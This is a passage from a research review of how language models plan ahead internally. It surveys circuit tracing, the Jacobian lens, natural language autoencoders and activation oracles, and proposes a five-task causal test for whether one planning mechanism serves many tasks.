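There is little direct evidence on whether reinforcement learning strengthens latent planning in language models. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses mathematically how different learning methods affect the accuracy and diversity of a model's plans, but it does not look for latent plans. The Sokoban network shows that rewards can produce internal planning in a network trained from scratch, but not that they can strengthen it in a language model. In the Tele-Lens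 study, later words were easier to predict in the 7B model trained with reinforcement learning than in Qwen3-32B, but the two models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the rewards.

The mixed results on instruction tuning do not settle the question either, because those comparisons do not separate the effect of rewards from the effect of other training.

Reinforcement learning could even reduce latent planning. If a model is rewarded for a correct final answer and can write at any length beforehand, it may improve most easily by writing out more of its plan. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the shared medium hurt performance on mathematics much less when the model wrote out its steps, which suggests that writing can replace some internal computation.

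A fair test of whether reinforcement learning makes a model plan more would compare the same model before and after that training, on tasks it has to answer without written reasoning. It would also need a second copy trained to imitate the first copy's successful answers. If only the copy trained with rewards chose earlier words to fit later ones more often than before, the rewards would be the likely cause. If both copies did so equally, practice on good examples would be enough to explain the change.

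## Methods that could produce a general account

A general account of planning would explain results on several tasks with the same parts of a model and predict what happens on tasks nobody has tried. Feature circuits describe mechanisms in the most detail, but each one covers a single prompt. Three newer tools (the Jacobian lens, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles) turn activations into readable words but reveal much less about how the model computed those activations. The most promising approach is to use the newer tools to guess what a model has planned, then test the guess by changing the model's activations.

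### Circuit tracing in larger models

Tracing circuits takes fairly little compute once someone has trained the transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen estimate that their experiments take about a day on one high-end processor. But they report a lack of open transcoders for large models. The set they used stops at Qwen-3 14B, so they could test what Qwen-3 32B wrote but could not trace how it arrived there. Planning increased with model size in their results, so the larger models that lack open transcoders are the most worth tracing.

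Researchers may have two alternatives to transcoders. Work by Arora and colleagues suggests that researchers may be able to trace circuits through single neurons. Researchers can also use probes, but they have to train new ones for each task, and probes give a less detailed picture.

Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, and adding more transcoders would not change that. Hanna and Ameisen needed separate experiments to test what makes Qwen-3 attend back to the first line of a couplet. Using a plan includes determining when to draw on it, so a general account of planning will need many such experiments.

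Long plans also lack an obvious starting point for the trace. Researchers can trace a couplet back from its rhyme, but a model may lead a reader towards a conclusion over many sentences. Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing back from a high-level action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. Researchers would first find a direction in the activations that corresponds to the action, for instance by subtracting the average activation in responses without the action from the average in responses with it. They would then trace back from that direction as they now do from a token's score.

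This method could help with the mystery story that needs a smudged signature, although nobody has tried it. Researchers could find a direction by comparing sentences that plant a clue with sentences that only describe a room. The main risk is that the two sets also differ in tone or topic. Researchers would therefore have to show that adding the direction makes the model plant clues before they trace what led it to plant one.

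### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, either immediately or later. Gurnee and colleagues build it by measuring how small changes inside the model affect its output. It doesn't require a transcoder or a list of concepts chosen in advance.

Suppose a researcher slightly changes the activation *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> at layer ℓ and position *t*. The change spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at that position and every later one. A table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix records how strongly each part of the first activation affects each part of a later one. The lens averages these matrices over positions and over a thousand prompts:

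*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub>, for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

To read an activation *h*, the researcher multiplies it by this average and applies the model's usual last step:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*<sub>U</sub> norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub>*h*))

Here norm rescales the vector, and *W*<sub>U</sub> is the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for each token. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to output a word from the activation's effects in a single context.

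Swapping "fight" for "light" changed a planned word, and the same kind of swap can change a step in a model's reasoning. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's values along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

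They repeated this on 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

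The researchers then tested whether the lens directions affect the answer more than other directions do. They built a separate representation of each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. Only 10% to 15% of the variation in these representations lay along a small set of lens directions. Swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the lens directions in later layers.

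### What the ablation results suggest about planning

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, over a range of layers, and measured Sonnet 4.5's performance on 14 tasks. They left out directions for words the model was about to write, so that any drop in performance would reflect damage to its internal reasoning. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance barely changed on sentiment classification, multiple-choice knowledge questions and finding answers in a passage, but it fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summarization and writing sonnets.

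The sonnet result would be expected if writing poetry requires planned words to be in the shared medium that the lens reads. But a sonnet also needs a consistent subject and suitable vocabulary, and the ablation could have damaged either. A better test would apply the same ablation to couplets and measure separately whether the last word rhymes and whether the words before it lead up to it.

A line-wrapping experiment shows that some preparation for later text happens outside the medium. The model had to continue a passage with lines of similar length, breaking each new line at about the right column. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer to 65. The same replacement did not change where the model broke the line. Across 11 passages, number words appeared in the medium when the model had to report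 or use the count explicitly, but almost never when it only had to wrap the text.

### Limits of the lens

The lens is based on an average that gives some positions much more weight than others. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured how strongly each position affects itself and each later one, and found that a small share of the pairs dominates. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to one just after it. Others involve a few positions that affect, or are affected by, much of the text. The lens's readings therefore favour words the model will write soon and concepts tied to those few positions.

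This is a drawback for studying long plans. The lens detected "fight" at the start of a line that ended with it, so it can detect a word a line of verse ahead. But its failure to detect a word that appears three sentences later is poor evidence that the model had no plan for it. Yan and colleagues report that building the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects makes it much better at recovering intermediate concepts. They also tried to separate its short-range readings from its conceptual ones, but the two tended to improve or get worse together.

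The lens also works less well in early layers, because it treats everything between layer ℓ and the output as one linear step, and that approximation gets worse when more layers remain. Gurnee and colleagues found the readings largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the network, so the lens could miss a plan that forms there.

The lens's restriction to single tokens also limits its use for studying plans. A word like "accountant" is a problem if the model splits it into "acc" and one or more further tokens, and a whole statement like "the thief is left-handed" is a bigger problem. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) builds on the lens to address this limit. But even a lens with a direction for every phrase could list "thief", "smudge" and "letter" without showing that the smudge depends on the letter.

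### Natural language autoencoders

A written description can express such a relation. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them together by repeating four steps:

1. Take an activation *h* from a fixed layer while the original model reads ordinary text.
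2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions *z* of it.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into a vector, *R*(*z*).
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour descriptions that led to small errors.

The error is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖². To report it on a common scale, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

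1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the pair does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8.

A plan could easily be in the part that is lost. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens directions active at any one time account for at most 10% of the variation in an activation but most of the effect on multi-step reasoning. A verbalizer could therefore score 0.8 and still omit the planned word, because the score measures how much of the activation the text preserves, not how much each part affects the model's behaviour.

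The verbalizer also needs preparation before this training, because an untouched copy of the model produces nonsense when given an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicted the next words, then trained the verbalizer on the resulting summaries. This creates a difficulty for studying planning, because the verbalizer has learned to write about what is likely to come next. It might infer from a mention of carrots and "grab it" that the line will end in "rabbit", even if the original model had not yet done so. The researchers acknowledge that a verbalizer could in principle make inferences that go beyond the activation.

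The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. The record of an agent's work can be far longer.

### Confabulated descriptions

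The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims (for example, that a passage concerns Korean history) were true more often than specific ones (that it names a particular king). Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The researchers checked only claims about the text, because nobody knew the right answer for claims about the model's thinking. Claims about plans were therefore not checked, and the most useful ones are specific, which was the less reliable kind among claims about the text.

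Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness follows from the training objective, because a description succeeds if it contains enough information to pick out the right activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does.

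*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with 40 conversations. The true description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat fluent versions of itself with one, two or four claims falsified only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A falsified version might, for example, change "the line will end in 'rabbit'" to "the line will end in 'habit'". The method may therefore be good at showing that a model is preparing a rhyme about an animal but often fail to identify which word it has chosen.

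Some of this may improve. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, replaced the single target with the whole range of activations that a description could fit. In three families of open models, this kept the gains in useful information and slowed the growth of confabulation. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly flat during training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims and let the verbalizer read several layers and positions at once, which would suit a plan spread over several tokens. They also found that long training can make the descriptions worse for some auditing tasks, so a higher reconstruction score does not always mean a better tool.

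### Activation oracles

With an autoencoder, researchers have to hope that the description mentions the plan. An activation oracle lets them ask. It is a copy of the model, fine-tuned to take activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training data | Example question | Source of the right answer |
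|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a hidden instruction | What is the assistant's tone? | The instruction |
| Seven classification datasets | Is this sentiment positive? | Existing labels |
| Ordinary text and conversations | What are the next 10 tokens? | The text itself |

The first two kinds depend on labels, so researchers can use them only for properties they already know how to identify. The third needs no labels, and adding it improved most results. None of the three supplies examples of plans, because nobody has a collection of activations labelled with what the model had planned.

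The oracles did well at finding information that the input didn't contain. In one test, 20 models had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. An oracle that had never been trained on activations from those models named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Training an oracle also takes little compute, about 10 processor-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

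Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little evidence. A question such as "Will this line end in 'rabbit'?" makes the problem worse by suggesting an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar oracles, simple wording changes shifted scores by up to 10%. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to detect particular concepts, so a "no" can also be misleading.

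For planning, the most serious problem is what *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. The oracle may recover the preceding text from the activation and answer from that text alone. Given the activation after "grab it", it could reconstruct the line about the carrot, generate a rhyme itself and report "rabbit". Training on upcoming tokens encourages this because it rewards good guesses about the continuation, whether or not the model has planned one. Even a reliable oracle would report only what a model represents. Karvonen and colleagues say that an oracle doesn't reveal the mechanism, so it can't show whether the model compared "rabbit" with "habit" or generated only one candidate.

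### Testing the tools on known planners

Researchers can test how far to trust these tools by using them on networks whose plans they already understand. The tree-searching transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues would be a good first case for the Jacobian lens. In the earlier example with root A and goal H, the lens should show H, F and C becoming prominent in that order over successive layers. It should not show G, which is connected to C but not on the path. A lens that showed C, F and H all at once would reveal the plan but not how the network made it.

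Researchers could use the Sokoban network to test methods for finding circuits. They would give one group the network without the labels that Taufeeque and colleagues gave its channels, and ask the group to find the parts that store and extend routes. Comparing the group's answer with the known path channels would show how many it missed and how many other parts it wrongly included. This test wouldn't work for autoencoders and oracles of the kinds described here, because the network can't use language to describe its activations.

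Testing those tools requires a language model with a known plan, which researchers would have to create. They could fine-tune two copies of a model to follow the same first line with second lines that end differently, one in "rabbit" and the other in "habit". They would then use patching to confirm that each copy chooses its ending before it starts the second line. At the line break, both copies have processed the same text. A tool that infers the ending from the text would tend to report the same word for both, while a tool that detects the plan should distinguish them. A third copy, confirmed by patching not to choose its ending in advance, would show how often the tool reports a plan that doesn't exist.

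None of the papers on these tools proposes these three tests. A tool that passes them might still fail on a large model's ordinary writing, where plans may be weaker and less tidy. But if a tool fails on a plan that researchers understand completely, they have little reason to trust its results on plans they understand less well.

### A mechanism found on several tasks

The nearest precedent for a cross-task study of planning is *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), which concerns length. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." For targets below 11 words, the model almost always wrote a sentence of exactly the right length.

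To find out what makes the model end a sentence, the researchers paired prompts that asked for the same last word but different lengths. They cut off the longer sentence where the shorter one would end, then patched in activations from the shorter prompt. Patching at the token "-word", from about layer 4 to layer 18, made the model much more likely to write the last word, "telescope", immediately. Three attention heads in layer 18 read the length from that token. One is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third near the end, and their combined output grows as the sentence nears the requested length.

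The model uses the same heads when the prompt doesn't state a length. After reading two random strings of equal length, it predicts that a third will be the same length. Patching the tokens that close the first two strings changed the length it predicted for the third. The model represented stated and inferred lengths in similar ways, and the arrangement of these representations matched one earlier researchers had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-wrapping. Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text for places where the heads were active, and found them predicting the ends of quoted tweets and laying out tables.

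This is good evidence that one mechanism can serve many tasks, and even that different models learn similar mechanisms. But this mechanism tracks how much room is left, and the prompt supplied the final word, so the result doesn't show whether the words before "telescope" prepare for it. The result also fits poorly with the idea that everything shared passes through the medium that the Jacobian lens reads, since swapping counts there did not change where Claude broke lines.

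### One causal test for five tasks

Researchers could apply the same strategy to the content of a plan. The following design is a new proposal that borrows its interventions from the studies above. It uses five tasks in which a later word or step should determine an earlier one, and the model must answer without writing out its reasoning.

| Task | Swap that should change the early choice | Expected change | Swap that should not change it |
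|---|---|---|---|
| Article before a noun | accountant → bookkeeper | "an" → "a" | accountant → auditor |
| Verb before a number | 1 → 3 | "is" → "are" | 3 → 2, in prompts where the answer is 3 |
| Sentence that opens with the first letter of its final colour | blue → green | B word → G word | blue → black |
| Path from A to H in the tree | F → D | C → B | F → G |
| Second line of a couplet | fight → light | Words that lead to the new rhyme | No exact equivalent |

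Researchers would run the tasks on several open models, such as Qwen-3 14B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, with at least 200 prompts per task. At a success rate of 50%, that gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points. They would drop any task that a model can't do. Most models would probably need fine-tuning for the tree task, and fine-tuning could create a new mechanism, so researchers should count those results separately.

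The first intervention would test whether the tasks share a format for plans. Researchers would build a representation of each planned item by averaging the model's activations at points where unrelated text implies that item. Representations of node labels would have to come from other trees, because the labels have no meaning outside a tree. Researchers would then swap two of these representations before the model makes its early choice, using the same layers and strength on every task. They would choose these settings on the article and verb tasks before trying the others, so that the settings could not be tuned to the remaining tasks.

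A successful swap would not by itself show a shared mechanism, because a model could represent "blue" the same way in every task and still use separate circuits to turn it into an article, an opening letter or a lead-in to a rhyme. The second intervention would therefore target the circuits. For each task, researchers would find the smallest set of attention heads and MLPs whose outputs reproduce the effect of the swap. They would then disable that set on all five tasks by replacing its outputs with their averages, and measure how often the early choice still suits the ending.

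A table with five rows and five columns can show how much disrupting the model parts identified for each task harms performance on every task. If one mechanism serves all five tasks, the damage should be large throughout the table. It should be large only on the diagonal, where the parts came from the task being tested, if each task has its own mechanism. Grammar tasks might also share a mechanism that couplets don't use, which would appear as a block of large values.

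Several controls are needed to interpret the table:

- **Random parts.** Disabling equally many randomly chosen heads and MLPs shows how much damage any loss of that size would do.
- **Tasks without planning.** These include naming a rhyme for "night" and answering a two-step question in one word. If they suffer as much as the five main tasks, the parts do something more general than planning.
- **Direct effects.** Repeating the swap with all other parts held at their usual values, as Hanna and Ameisen did, shows whether the representation of "accountant" simply contains a preference for "an".
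- **Split prompts.** Researchers would find the parts twice for each task, using different halves of its prompts. If the two sets don't transfer even within one task, the search is too unreliable to compare different tasks.

The evidence would count against a shared mechanism if disabling the parts found on half of a task's prompts severely hurt performance on the other half, but hurt performance on other tasks no more than disabling random parts. If this happened in every model, Hanna and Ameisen's piecemeal view would be much better supported than it is now. If the swaps still worked on all five tasks, the models would have a common way of representing planned words and steps across tasks, but not a common way of preparing for them.
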